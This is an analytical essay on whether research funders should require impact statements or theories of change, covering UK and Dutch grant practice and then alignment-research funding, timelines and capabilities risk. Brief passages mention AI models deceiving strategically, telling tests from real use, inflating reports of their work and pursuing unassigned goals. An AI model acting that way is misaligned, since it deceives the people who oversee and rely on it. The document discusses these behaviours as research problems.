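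Bennett stresses that the councils wanted plans, not predictions. Applicants who saw no route to impact could use the two pages to explain why, though Bennett strongly advised against it. Some of the guide's other tips show how easily a plan turns into a promise. Bennett suggests that the best summaries identify a problem outside academia that the project will fix, and that applicants should argue that the work can't wait. Bennett also recommends setting up an advisory panel, partly because it takes little thought and gives an early-stage project something tangible to put in the plan.

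Academics who had chaired panels for the arts and humanities council told Essex that impact was a secondary consideration. They said an excellent impact plan could not rescue an average project but could help decide between two excellent ones. RCUK (2015), the councils' joint body at the time, then made an acceptable statement of impact a condition of funding. The plan was therefore both a requirement and a tie-breaker, and tie-breakers matter a good deal when a funder receives more excellent proposals than it can afford to support.

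### Why UKRI dropped the plan

UKRI's executive committee decided this in December 2019, according to Research Professional News, which saw an internal memo about the decision. UKRI credited the plans with helping to change research culture. But a passage of the memo reproduced with Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela's *Coherence Front to Back Key to Usable Impact Statements* (2020) says that, in most cases, the information did not "enable us to make better funding decisions". This is stronger evidence than a critic's complaint because it comes from the organisation that had asked for the plans. It is still an administrator's judgement, made during a drive to cut paperwork, and the passage includes no data.

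Ministers gave a different reason in the UK government's *Boost for UK science with unlimited visa offer*, which promised to remove an unnecessary requirement to "precisely forecast the long-term benefits" of unpredictable projects. In Research Professional News' *The Government wants to make applications easier*, a sceptical columnist did not recognise this description of the policy, and the official guidance supports the columnist.

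Many researchers had still experienced it as a forecast. Times Higher Education's *Reforms put science at heart of UK's post-Brexit policy agenda* (2020) links the change to Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's most senior adviser, who had hosted a meeting with leading mathematicians. Dorothy Bishop, an Oxford psychologist who attended, recalled that removing the impact sections had emerged as a priority. She thought predicting impact could be "a crazy thing to do" for highly theoretical mathematics, but she worried about one adviser dictating the agenda.

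Applicants still had to address impact. At the engineering and physical sciences council, according to the University of Bath, it stopped being a separate criterion and moved into the main case for support, where reviewers judged the planned activities as part of the proposal's quality. The page limit stayed the same, as Laegran pointed out to colleagues at Edinburgh in *UKRI*, so every sentence about users left less space for the science. In *Not a Requiem for Impact*, Research Impact Canada welcomed the end of the separate section, because applicants tend to write one at the last minute and reviewers can easily approve it without much scrutiny.

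STFC (2021), the council that funds astronomy and particle physics, soon went the other way. It announced that impact was now a primary criterion for all its grants and gave reviewers a five-point scale for scoring it. The top score for work with outside users required detailed examples of how those users might apply the research, clear objectives, and evidence of their involvement, such as letters of support. In 2014, according to Bennett, the councils had refused to consider such letters.

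STFC does not count scientific impact under this criterion, yet it requires every proposal to develop some opportunity for impact, however distant. An astronomer can meet that requirement by running a schools programme about the telescope. Pupils would benefit from the programme whether or not the astronomer discovered anything, though it may still be worth the money. When applicants can't foresee the uses of a discovery, a compulsory section encourages them to add an activity with foreseeable benefits, and reviewers then score that activity. Research Professional News reported that by January 2022 UKRI was consulting on what part impact should play in proposals.

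### What applicants admitted

Officials and applicants had quite different ideas of what went into the two-page statements. In *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, Chubb and Watermeyer (2017) interviewed 50 senior academics about the statements they had written. The academics worked at two research-intensive universities, one in Britain and one in Australia, a country with a similar requirement. Some had also reviewed statements, according to Times Higher Education. The interviewees described exaggeration as normal, and one British professor said, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies."

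Most of them blamed competition for money. An Australian professor thought that anyone too scrupulous to embellish would soon be in trouble with the head of department. Applicants in theoretical and "pure" research were the most uncomfortable and had the least idea what to write. Not everyone considered embellishment dishonest, and one Australian lecturer preferred to call it being imaginative about how the work might fit into a bigger picture.

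Fifty interviews can't show how many statements were exaggerated, or by how much. The two universities may not be typical, and people who resent a rule are often keen to talk about it. *Impact sensationalism* (2016), Chubb and Watermeyer's account of the study, includes a reply from Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council. He said that a few proposals went too far, but that most were accurate and expert reviewers were good at judging what was plausible.

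Byrne was defending a system he had run, but he and the professors could both be right. Reviewers can probably catch a wild claim. They will have much more trouble spotting a 20 per cent chance of impact presented as 40 per cent, and this sort of exaggeration does more harm to selection. Suppose most applicants double their true chance of impact, and reviewers, knowing this, halve every figure. A team with a 20 per cent chance writes 40 and gets credit for 20, while an honest team with a 30 per cent chance writes 30, gets credit for 15 and loses to the weaker project. Halving gets the average right but penalises the applicants who told the truth. Overpromising also hurts the funder after the award, because a team that exaggerated its statement to win the money has little use for it when an experiment fails.

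Embellishing the impact section would help applicants only if reviewers took it seriously, and it isn't clear that they did. Some of Chubb and Watermeyer's interviewees said that impact had never been a deciding factor when they assessed grants, and others said the opposite.

### What reviewers rewarded

Science Foundation Ireland asked reviewers to comment separately on economic and societal impact. In *How to evaluate ex ante impact of funding proposals?*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2020) analysed the reviews from its Investigators' Programme. The reviewers favoured short-term, tangible impacts, particularly commercial ones. They wrote more concretely about an applicant's planned activities and partnerships than about the eventual benefits. They also repeatedly discussed the work's scientific importance, although the section was meant for economic and societal impact.

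In a later article about the study, Ma reports that some reviewers thought long-term impact was impossible to judge because it depended on results that did not yet exist. Reviewers may therefore have focused on quick, commercial results because they could assess them, not because they thought them more valuable. The effect on a ranking would be much the same, since reviewers would give specific praise to a project with an industrial partner and only general praise to one that might reshape a field in fifteen years.

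We don't know how much this changed who won funding, because the study examines reviewers' comments and not the decisions. A little evidence suggests that basic research did not always suffer. In Times Higher Education's *Embracing impact (seduced by the Dark Side?)*, a long-standing critic of the British policy describes submitting a proposal twice to the engineering and physical sciences council. The referees and the panel liked the impact plan both times. The council had always insisted that fundamental research with no commercial aim would not be at a disadvantage, and the critic conceded that the council had deserved more trust. But the proposal still needed a second attempt, which fits the Essex guide's statement that impact is secondary.

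Ma proposes that funders ask for different things in different programmes. If a programme exists to produce patents or products with industry, reviewers can reasonably judge whether the plan is feasible and how long it will take. For exploratory research, Ma would have reviewers ignore possible impact and look at the process, such as which outside groups the applicants already work with and what they plan to do together.

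Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela suggest a similar test that is harder to fake. They would ask whether users' knowledge has shaped the early choices in a proposal, such as its question and method, because those choices limit what the project can do later. An interpretability team that had drawn up its question with testing staff, and planned to try its method on their tests, would be fairly committed to producing something those staff could use, whereas a team that promised a workshop in the project's last month would not. Nobody has yet shown that proposals which pass this test have more impact. The test also favours applicants who already know potential users, which would be a drawback for a funder trying to bring newcomers into a field.

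### Can researchers foresee their impact at all?

Many of Chubb and Watermeyer's interviewees thought the exercise was impossible. The best evidence against this view comes from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), Britain's periodic assessment of university research, for which universities submit case studies of research that had an effect outside academia. In *How unpredictable is research impact?*, Yaqub, Malkov and Siepel (2023) traced these case studies back to the original grant applications, matching case studies to grants in 2,194 pairs.

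For all 2,194 pairs, the study compared the topic of the eventual impact with the remit of the council that had funded the research. For 209 pairs, about a tenth of the total, it also compared the impact the applicants had anticipated with the impact the university later claimed. The study's best-known figure, that 76 per cent matched, comes from this smaller group, or about 159 pairs. The study concluded that impact is broadly predictable, though unpredictability remains important.

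The match is in general direction. An earlier version of the paper by Yaqub and colleagues found that research delivered impact with "largely the same orientation" as the researchers had envisaged. An applicant could get the direction right and still be badly wrong about the size or likelihood of the benefit. Research Impact Canada's *How unpredictable is research impact?* reports consistency of 61 per cent for grants from the arts and humanities council but only 27 per cent in the life sciences. Every figure it gives for a single field is below 76 per cent, so these figures probably reflect a stricter comparison, perhaps of whether the same users appear in both documents.

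A more serious limit is that every project in the sample had an impact that a university chose to submit. The earlier version, Yaqub, Malkov and Siepel (2022), warns that the REF may be leaving out unpredicted and indirect impacts. Such omissions could easily produce the whole result. Suppose that, of 200 impacts, 100 went as planned and 100 were unforeseen. Universities want cases they can document, so they might submit 80 of the planned impacts and only 25 of the unforeseen ones. Then 80 of the 105 submitted cases, or 76 per cent, would match their original applications, although half of all the impacts were unforeseen.

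The sample also leaves out failed projects, which had impact statements too. Without knowing how often those statements were equally good, we can't tell whether a good statement helps a funder choose projects that will succeed. If 76 per cent of both the successful and the failed projects had convincing plans, scoring the plans would be no better than choosing at random. Research Impact Canada takes the study as proof that researchers who call impact unpredictable are wrong. The study does show that many researchers whose work turned out to be useful had a fair idea of the use beforehand, which is enough to justify asking researchers about expected uses, but not ranking them by their answers.

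It also does little to answer Richard Ngo's point about the greatest breakthroughs, since these could fall in the unpredicted quarter of cases or be missing from the REF altogether.

In just over half of the cases, researchers worked with the intended users during the project (co-production). The earlier version of the paper reports that impact was especially likely to go as planned in these cases. Working with users may keep a project on course, or researchers may be more likely to involve users when they already know who wants their results. Either way, a funder can learn more from a named partner who is already involved than from a paragraph about future beneficiaries.

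### The Dutch alternative

The British councils used one form for everybody. It allowed an exemption, but advisers told people not to claim it. NWO, the Dutch research council, varies the requirement with the purpose of the grant. UMCG's *NWO strategy to increase the chance of societal impact*, a summary for researchers at Groningen's university hospital, describes three approaches. "Impact Outlook" is for research with mainly scientific aims, "Impact Plan" is for research that could make an important contribution to solving a problem in society, and "Impact Focus" is for applying existing knowledge.

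The first two appear side by side in NWO's *Onderzoek op Routes door Consortia 2025* (2025), a call worth up to €81 million with one award for each of twelve themes. Ten themes, including safer and more recyclable children's toys and the supply of clean drinking water, require an Impact Plan, which applicants write with the people who would use the results. The plan must explain how they expect the research to affect society, how the research is designed to achieve that, and what each partner will do. This is effectively an applicant's theory of change, and it is more demanding than the British plan.

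The other two themes are new forms of symmetry in physics and the evolution of life on Earth and beyond. Teams applying under these need only write an Impact Outlook, in which they consider where others might apply their results, including distant possibilities. NWO does not expect them to aim at any change in society, so the physicists don't have to make up a user for their results. Ma recommends roughly this division.

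NWO also puts a lot of work into making sure the plans are genuine. Lead applicants must attend workshops where they meet possible partners. In 2025, NWO extended the time between the workshops and the deadline from three or four months to eight, because teams had asked for longer. Projects that run for more than four years have a review partway through, but the team conducts it itself in a workshop with its partners, so it uses the plan mainly to steer the project. This approach takes considerable resources, and makes more sense for an award of up to €6.75 million than for a two-year grant to three people.

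Even so, the Dutch plans may have encouraged exaggeration. *Promising Impact*, a 2026 conference paper by Gaillard, compares how researchers described expected impact in NWO applications before and after impact plans became mandatory. Gaillard argues that the requirement reflects and reinforces the idea that discovery leads predictably to benefits for society, and that this can give applicants an incentive to overpromise systematically. Historians and sociologists of science have long criticised that idea as false.

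The conference abstract doesn't quantify the change, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the new form from a general shift in how scientists write about their work. But the comparison uses what applicants wrote, whereas Chubb and Watermeyer relied on what academics said about their own writing, and its findings are similar. NWO tells applicants in its call that impact never comes from research alone and often arrives years after a project has ended. Applicants competing for a single award may still feel safer describing a smooth path from research to impact.

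### Did the requirement change the research?

Defenders of the statements valued what researchers did as a result of writing them, and few defended them as forecasts. Jude Fransman of the Open University conceded in *Removing pathways to impact could see research lose its way* (2020) that the British sections had unclear criteria and were too open to interpretation. But Fransman argued that they forced applicants to think about where people would use the research and what those people wanted, and let reviewers check whether partners had helped to design the project. Fransman feared that without them reviewers would go back to judging applications on academic excellence, contribution to the discipline and fit with the councils' priorities.

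Applicants could also use the plan to request funds for working with outside groups. The University of Oxford's *What do the recent changes to Pathways to Impact mean* estimates that around 15 per cent of researchers in its science departments were using it to ask for public engagement money. The deadline gave researchers a reason to ask for help and gave the university's advisers a chance to offer it. But many researchers left the section until the end and assumed that it didn't count. An STFC report, which Oxford mentions in introducing its own guidance, examined why the plans were not necessarily producing the activities they described. The response was clearer and longer guidance on how to write a plan.

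The Institute of Development Studies had perhaps the most practical experience of using the statements. It helped run a scheme that connected more than 200 research projects on global development with policymakers. Its staff found the statements pretty thin and thought many researchers had treated them as a formality, but the statements were still a useful starting point for working out which projects needed which introductions. When the staff mapped all the projects together, they found that single studies rarely changed a policy. Influence came through networks and from bodies of research that built up over years.

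That finding is a reason to prefer a funder's theory of change to an applicant's. If thirty projects jointly change how officials think, none of the applicants could have described the process accurately, but someone looking across the whole portfolio might have. IDS and the university staff who helped researchers carry out their plans both used the statements after the funding decisions, so a funder could get most of this benefit by asking only the successful applicants, who no longer have anything to gain from exaggerating. The funder would lose the chance to influence a project's design, which Fransman cared about most, though an unscored question or a conversation before the deadline might preserve some of that.

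The requirement plainly changed the text of proposals, and often made it less honest. Its effect on reviewers' choices is much less certain, and UKRI, which had the most experience with the requirement, thought it mostly hadn't improved those choices. Some researchers probably worked more with the people who might use their research, mainly when the plan came with money or someone to help. It is still unclear whether the research itself became more useful or less adventurous. A funder could answer part of that question quite cheaply by asking a random half of its applicants for a theory of change and following both halves for several years.

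## Is alignment research different enough to change the answer?

For HHMI, the NIH and the British research councils, a discovery was still worth having if it took fifteen years to become useful. Alignment funders may not have that long. They also want to reduce risk rather than produce well-cited papers, and some of the work they fund could increase that risk. The researchers they fund disagree about which approach will work. These differences change what the earlier evidence implies, though not all of them favour asking for more theories of change.

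### What is a late result worth?

Suppose alignment research can help only until some very capable AI system arrives, and that the system has the same chance *h* of arriving each year. A result in year *t* then comes in time with probability (1 − *h*)^*t*, so a result in year five must be 1/(1 − *h*)³ times as valuable as one in year two to have the same expected value.

| Yearly chance that the window closes (per cent) | Still open in year two (per cent) | Still open in year five (per cent) | How many times as valuable the year-five result must be |
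|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 77 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 64 | 33 | 1.95 |
| 50 | 25 | 3 | 8.00 |

HHMI's awards raised the number of top-percentile papers by 43 or 96 per cent, depending on the estimate, but took four to five years to show an effect. As a rough comparison, if ordinary grants produced results in year two and long awards in year five, a 20 per cent chance each year that results would come too late to matter would cancel the gain even on the higher estimate. At 5 per cent, the long awards would still do better on either estimate.

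The calculation undervalues slow work because it counts late results as worthless. Companies will probably keep correcting and replacing their systems after the first very capable one, and some late results will help them. If a late result keeps half its value, the multiple at 20 per cent falls from 1.95 to 1.24.

Uncertainty about the deadline also favours slow work. If a funder thinks it equally likely that the window has a 5 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of closing each year, the correct multiple is 1.43, not the 2.6 that comes from averaging the two chances to 27.5 per cent. At 50 per cent a year, even the year-two result will probably be late, so most of the value of either result comes from the 5 per cent case.

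Google DeepMind's interpretability team responds differently to its own uncertainty. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team particularly values work that would produce results within two to five years, because it gives real weight to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities) arriving in that time. It thinks those scenarios are the most important to influence. If results count double in the fast case, the multiple in the example rises from 1.43 to 1.68, which somewhat strengthens the case for faster work but doesn't rule out slower projects.

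A deadline weakens the case for long projects more than the case for exploration. In the example based on Manso's model, trying the new method lowered expected successes by 0.10 in the first period and raised them by 0.16 in the second. If the window has a 20 per cent chance of closing each year and each period lasts two years, the gain shrinks to 0.16 × 0.64, or 0.102, which barely exceeds the loss. If each period lasts three months, exploring is still worthwhile even at 50 per cent a year, since the gain is 0.16 × 0.84, or about 0.13. A funder who expects little time should therefore look for exploratory work that quickly shows whether an idea is any good.

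### How soon might the window close?

In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, predicted AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Earlier that year he had been saying three to five years, according to the Chinese news site The Paper in *From “Three to Five Years” to “Two to Three Years”* (2026).

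Other forecasts have given much longer timelines. FAR.AI's *Big Picture AI Safety*, which reports interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024, also lists some larger collections of predictions about human-level AI. The median date was 2047 in a survey with 1,714 respondents and 2031 on the forecasting site Metaculus.

Seen from early 2024, a median of 2047 implies a chance of about 3 per cent a year, and 2031 implies about 9 per cent. If Hassabis means an even chance within two and a half years, that is about 24 per cent a year. Over this range, a result that takes three years longer would have to be 1.1 to 2.3 times as valuable to justify the wait. The long awards in the rough comparison above would be worthwhile at 9 per cent a year but not at 24.

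Some of the disagreement is about definitions. In the interviews, human-level AI meant a system that could do nearly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person. Hassabis's definition requires every human cognitive ability, and he has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system given only the physics of 1911 would have to work out general relativity. None of these dates marks the point when alignment research stops helping, because a system could become dangerous before it passed Hassabis's test, and research might still be useful afterwards.

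Recent experience counts against the longest forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders, by contrast, were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. If Hassabis's forecast were off by the same factor, his two to three years would become two to nine. But a pattern found in such short forecasts may not hold for longer ones.

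Even people who expect AGI soon can disagree about what to do. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wrote in *The Plan* (2021) that he would work on understanding the field's basic concepts until AGI was 18 to 24 months away, then use the remaining time to build something from whatever he had understood. He thought that even partial progress on those concepts was worth more than anything else he could do. For someone who accepts Hassabis's forecast, the time to start building is close.

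A funder can't know when AGI will arrive, but it can publish the date it is planning for. Otherwise one applicant will assume AGI is three years away and another fifteen, and reviewers will have no fair way to compare their theories of change.

### Easy problems and bottlenecks

Most of the economic studies counted citations, but alignment funders have no comparable measure of reduced risk. Wentworth thinks the field can't even tell whether a result brings it closer to its goal. *The Plan* compares improving today's measures of alignment to extending the range of gliders in the hope of reaching the moon. The gliders would fly further each time, but this work would never produce a rocket.

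In a 2024 post-mortem on the field, Wentworth argued that alignment researchers mostly choose problems because they are easy rather than because they are likely bottlenecks. This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest, because easy problems produce visible results, which attract money and recruits, and the recruits copy the work they see.

Citations would tend to reward the same behaviour. Many people can build on a paper about a popular, manageable problem, but in a crowded area someone else would probably have found the result soon. DeepMind's team advises researchers to look for neglected topics partly for this reason. So although the HHMI study is evidence that grant terms can change what scientists work on, a 43 per cent rise in highly cited alignment papers might not reduce risk at all.

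The team agrees with Wentworth that measures can mislead, because the scores of its sparse autoencoders improved while the team learned little. To get a better measure, it suggests that researchers pick a task on today's models and ask whether success would convince them that they had made progress towards a larger goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score perfectly and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

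*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* draws on lessons from many projects, but it presents Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as unusually clear evidence that interpretability work can succeed without deep understanding. It says the researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model. They found the most effective direction to subtract by comparing the model's activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked better than sparse autoencoders, which had taken the field far more effort.

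Wentworth could reply that this was just a longer glider flight. Whether he would be right depends largely on how much the first dangerous systems resemble today's, and so partly on when they arrive. If they arrive in two years, they will probably be similar, and a method that works on Claude is a good start. If they arrive in fifteen, there is more time for a deeper theory to develop and for today's methods to become obsolete.

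Another reply is that most progress in any field is incremental, and that research can cut the risk considerably without solving alignment. This is reasonable if the risk comes from many separate failures that people can fix one at a time, but much weaker if one hard problem makes all the partial fixes useless.

Funders also have difficulty telling who is working on a bottleneck. Wentworth chose to study abstraction, the way a mind or a machine reduces a complicated world to concepts such as "tree" or "car". He had a good reason, since many other questions in alignment seemed to depend on it. But he wrote that he did not expect other people to find his path to success plausible yet. A panel scoring his proposal would probably have found that path implausible and turned the proposal down.

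Yet Wentworth did have a theory of change. He set out the order in which he would tackle the problems, said what solving each would make possible, and gave himself a better than even chance of finishing in time. His complaint also relies on the idea, since a problem can only be a bottleneck if it stands in the way of some goal. Funders therefore have good reason to ask applicants what their work would unblock, but they also have reason not to rank applicants by how convincing their whole theory of change sounds, because a convincing one is easier to write for an easy problem.

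### Could the research do harm?

Work on making a model do what people want also tends to make it more useful, and so more profitable to build. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. Richard Ngo, whose objection to theories of change opened this debate, is unsure whether such work has done more good than harm.

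Ngo has also asked whether anyone can draw a clear line between alignment research and capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful. If the two are so similar, he argues, it is hard to justify treating one as extremely good and the other as extremely bad. A project that DeepMind's team supervised shows the difficulty. The researchers studied what a language model learns when it is trained to reason. They suspected that the original model could already backtrack to correct its mistakes but didn't do so at the right times. They had the original model write the answers and used the trained model only to signal when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance. The finding helps explain reasoning models, but it might also help someone build them more cheaply.

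Even a small effect of this kind can do a lot of harm, because it shortens the time every project has. If a project raises the yearly chance that the window closes from 20 to 21 per cent, the chance that any other five-year project finishes in time falls from 32.8 to 30.8 per cent. Across a hundred such projects, that is equivalent to cancelling about six. Very few projects would move the yearly chance by a whole percentage point, but the team proposing one has little reason to consider this harm unless someone asks.

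Ngo thinks these risks favour scientific work over quick engineering fixes. He considers interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals and decisions are, to be almost the only parts of AI safety that look reliably beneficial. Critics answer that curiosity about intelligence also drove much of the progress that made AI dangerous. That history makes it hard to give curious researchers a general exemption from providing a theory of change, and if the benefits of a great discovery are unpredictable, its harms are too.

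A funder can still ask about foreseeable harms. Applicants would only have to say who else could use the result and whether it would help them build more powerful systems. They wouldn't need a five-step chain. The funder should ask for more detail about a new training method than about a theorem about agents, just as a virologist who wants to make a virus more infectious should have to explain more than one who wants to photograph it. Since applicants have an interest in playing down the danger, the funder should also ask someone outside the team.

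### Curiosity or working back from the goal?

In *The Plan*, Wentworth argues that alignment researchers can't yet divide their problem into steps or say which assumptions matter, both of which a theory of change requires. They don't know which questions are most important, which approximations work or what they can safely ignore. Engineers launching a satellite know these things because the methods that worked for earlier satellites will probably work for the next. Alignment researchers can always produce answers, but Wentworth sees strong reasons to doubt that most of their current answers will hold for new kinds of system.

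He expected this to change within about five years. By then, he thought, the field would have a general roadmap and a set of tools, or at least he would have one that worked for him. Five years later, researchers still disagree about where the field should go.

The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* suggest how deep the disagreement went. Seven of the experts thought the first human-level AI would be much like the language models of the time, and four leaned towards something quite different. Seven broadly accepted the standard story in which a misaligned system takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. They also disagreed about the field's mistakes. Some complained of too much abstract theorising, others of too little independent thought, and a handful objected to the interviews, saying that people in AI safety already spent too much time thinking about theories of impact.

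The sample was small and unrepresentative, and it included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had long been the best-known organization doing theoretical alignment work. But if experienced people differ this much, a new applicant who confidently lays out a five-step chain is probably guessing at much of it. Applicants may also guess what the funder believes and write that down, as British academics did with their impact statements. The proposals would then look more alike than the applicants' real views are.

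A shared theory can also go out of date quickly. Interpretability was one of the directions that most excited the interviewees, but by the end of 2025 DeepMind's team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models, a decision other researchers dispute. A funder who had accepted only that theory of change in 2024 would have had few alternatives.

Ngo makes the best general case for following curiosity. He worries that asking which work will have the most impact within ten years steers people away from important science, which often comes from a desire to understand something deeply. He wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and whose success people could recognise before having to rely on it. He says quick fixes may turn out to be enough, but that depending on them means trusting to luck.

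Some of the evidence for his view comes from DeepMind's own account. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the team presents as a model of useful research, began when Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. In another project, the group asked, "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. After a month or two of trying things without a definite goal, they found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to correspond to the character. They needed to find the pattern before they could ask a practical question, such as whether strengthening it would make a model harder to trick into misbehaving. DeepMind's team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with a measurable task.

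But Lindsey's group had unusual advantages. It was among the first to study the internals of each new Anthropic model, so there was plenty to discover, and its members were very good at judging which leads to follow. The DeepMind team thinks these advantages justified looser rules than it would recommend to most people. Few applicants for alignment grants will have access to an unreleased model.

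The case for working back from the goal is that it gives researchers feedback. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers easily fool themselves and learn faster when they regularly test their ideas on a real task. The team would hold this view even if AGI were twenty years away, because it believes long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps.

Working back from a goal can leave room to explore. In another project the team supervised, researchers tried to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the training data. They tried several methods that failed, and changed the data they were testing on, before they succeeded by removing the unwanted concepts from the model's internal activity. Their theory of change stayed the same throughout. Like ARPA-E's battery target, it specified what would count as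 success but not how to achieve it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. DeepMind's team concedes that undirected science may produce more of the greatest breakthroughs and wants some fraction of the field to do it, but believes that too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it. Ngo believes that a whole generation of safety researchers has gone too far the other way. Neither has counted how many researchers do each kind of work, and DeepMind's team admits that it finds the balance hard to judge. A funder could at least count its own grants. If nine out of ten start from a specific use at an AI company, the next grant should probably go to someone with a strange question, and vice versa.

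### What if AI does some of the exploring?

Trying an untested idea can take a researcher months, but AI systems can now do some of that work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that researchers have systematized some investigations of models enough for AI agents to carry them out.

It makes sense to try more ideas when testing them is cheaper. The funder in the earlier example had enough money for 40 years of project work, started 22 projects, reviewed them after a year and finished six, for an expected 1.76 breakthroughs. If AI halves the cost of the first year, the funder can start 31 projects and finish eight with the same money, for an expected total of about 2.5 breakthroughs.

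That gain depends on results being reported honestly. If inflated reports from AI systems raised the share of weak projects that passed the review from 20 to 40 per cent, the funder would be back to 1.76 breakthroughs at best, however it divided the money between starting and finishing projects.

AI labour also changes which projects people should do first. If AI systems will soon do a piece of research in weeks, a funder might do better to wait than to pay a team for two years. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith considers alignment research an especially important use of AI labour and examines how handing it over to AI could fail. People need reliable ways to check AI's alignment research before they hand the work over, so they can't wait for AI to develop those checks. A funder that supports work on these checks has good reason to ask who will use the results and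 by when, even if it lets the researchers choose their approach.

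## What do funders of alignment research ask of applicants?

Most funders of alignment research want to know how a project will help, but few require every applicant to write a theory of change. The UK government's AI Security Institute comes closest, but it worked on full theories of change only with shortlisted applicants. Other funders publish much of the theory themselves or leave the question to an evaluator.

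### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, in July 2025 with backing from governments, charities and AI companies. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries sent in more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60 with a total of £27 million, an average of about £450,000 a project. The grantees work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which announced the awards on 20 February 2026.

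For the first application, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave applicants up to 500 words to describe the problem and their solution, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. Reviewers judged whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. To count as actionable, a proposal needed tangible outputs and an outline of "pathways for impact", such as how the team would share its findings or see them applied in practice. The form had no separate box for these pathways, so applicants had to describe them in their other answers.

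This requirement was written and scored, but light. Like the old British Pathways to Impact plans, it left out most of the assumptions. (UKRI, which dropped those plans, is one of the project's backers.) Reviewers also wanted proposals to be original and to have clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes. Azoulay and Greenblatt's study of the NIH suggests that a new idea does well under criteria like these if it is unlikely to fail.

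The institute then gave each of the 101 shortlisted teams about four weeks with a research sponsor, who helped the team sharpen its theory of change, plan and budget. A panel that did not include the sponsor then assessed the full proposal. Each of the project's backers could also score proposals by its own criteria.

About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections came before anyone had helped the applicants with a theory of change, so a polished one could affect only the choice among the last 101, most of whom won. The help also reduced the advantage of people who already knew how to write one, which was useful for a fund that wanted newcomers from other fields. Providing it need not take much time. If a sponsor spent half a day a week on each team, helping all 101 would take 202 working days, or about one person's year.

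Asking for a theory of change did not stop the institute from funding unusual work. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. Developers might then be able to predict how training will turn out and steer it towards safer models. The team will test whether the method works at a meaningful scale and whether predictability gives any practical control. AI companies would still have to adopt the method, which may be the hardest step. In another project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying, among other things, whether designers could influence an AI system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets.

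The institute picked these examples to show the range of its grants, and outsiders can't see which applications it rejected. The examples show that exploratory research can get funded under a scored requirement, but not whether the requirement harmed such research.

The rules after the award are stricter than those for applying. The AI Security Institute pays monthly in arrears, once a team has submitted a report on its milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A team spending £300,000 over 18 months would have to cover nearly £17,000 in costs before its first payment. A university can do this much more easily than a small non-profit. At the end, staff review a final report to check that the team has met all the agreed outcomes.

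Funding under these terms depends more on meeting milestones than on the theory of change. The team has more freedom if the sponsor revises the milestones when a plan fails, as ARPA-E's programme directors do, than if it holds the team to its original deliverables.

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute promised a second round that summer, and in March its *Our priority research areas* still gave summer as the expected date. By August, the institute had posted a notice on *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants. There is therefore no second-round application form to compare with the first.

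### A list of areas with reasons

Open Philanthropy, a large American grant maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, supplied most of the theory of change itself in its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months. It listed 21 research areas, explained why each mattered, and published a longer guide with example projects and the requirements for each area.

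Open Philanthropy first asked applicants for a 300-word expression of interest, and they could expect a reply within two weeks. Those who got through sent more detail on their plans, organisation, timeline and budget. Small grants usually required only a short video call after that, while larger grants needed longer discussions. Open Philanthropy also described two scenarios that worried it and warned applicants that staff might ask them to connect their proposal to these. In the first, AI agents with roughly human abilities do much of the world's office work and pursue goals that nobody gave them. In the second, AI systems far exceed human abilities and today's safety methods stop working.

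The university team would have found this form easy. Its project fits one of Open Philanthropy's favourite areas, practical applications of methods for looking inside a model. The funder had also listed the problem the team wants to solve, AI systems that can tell tests from real opportunities, among the reasons safeguards might fail, so the team could have spent nearly all of its 300 words on the science.

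Open Philanthropy made the case for slow research on applicants' behalf. It acknowledged that fundamental research often takes years or decades to become useful, but described ways such research could still help. AI might take many years to become dangerously capable, or society might decide to slow it down. If neither happened, AI assistants might finish the research, and today's work could make those assistants more reliable. A theorist applying for money could accept this argument without predicting when AGI would arrive.

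Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list of research areas leaned towards topics its own evaluators knew, and it did not claim that these were objectively the most important. It marked eight areas as favourites and warned that proposals in three would face a high bar: conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, more transparent designs for language models, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. John Wentworth's research on abstraction would probably have fallen into the last of these. Open Philanthropy was willing to support some work outside its list, but its application form was easiest for people who already agreed with the funder.

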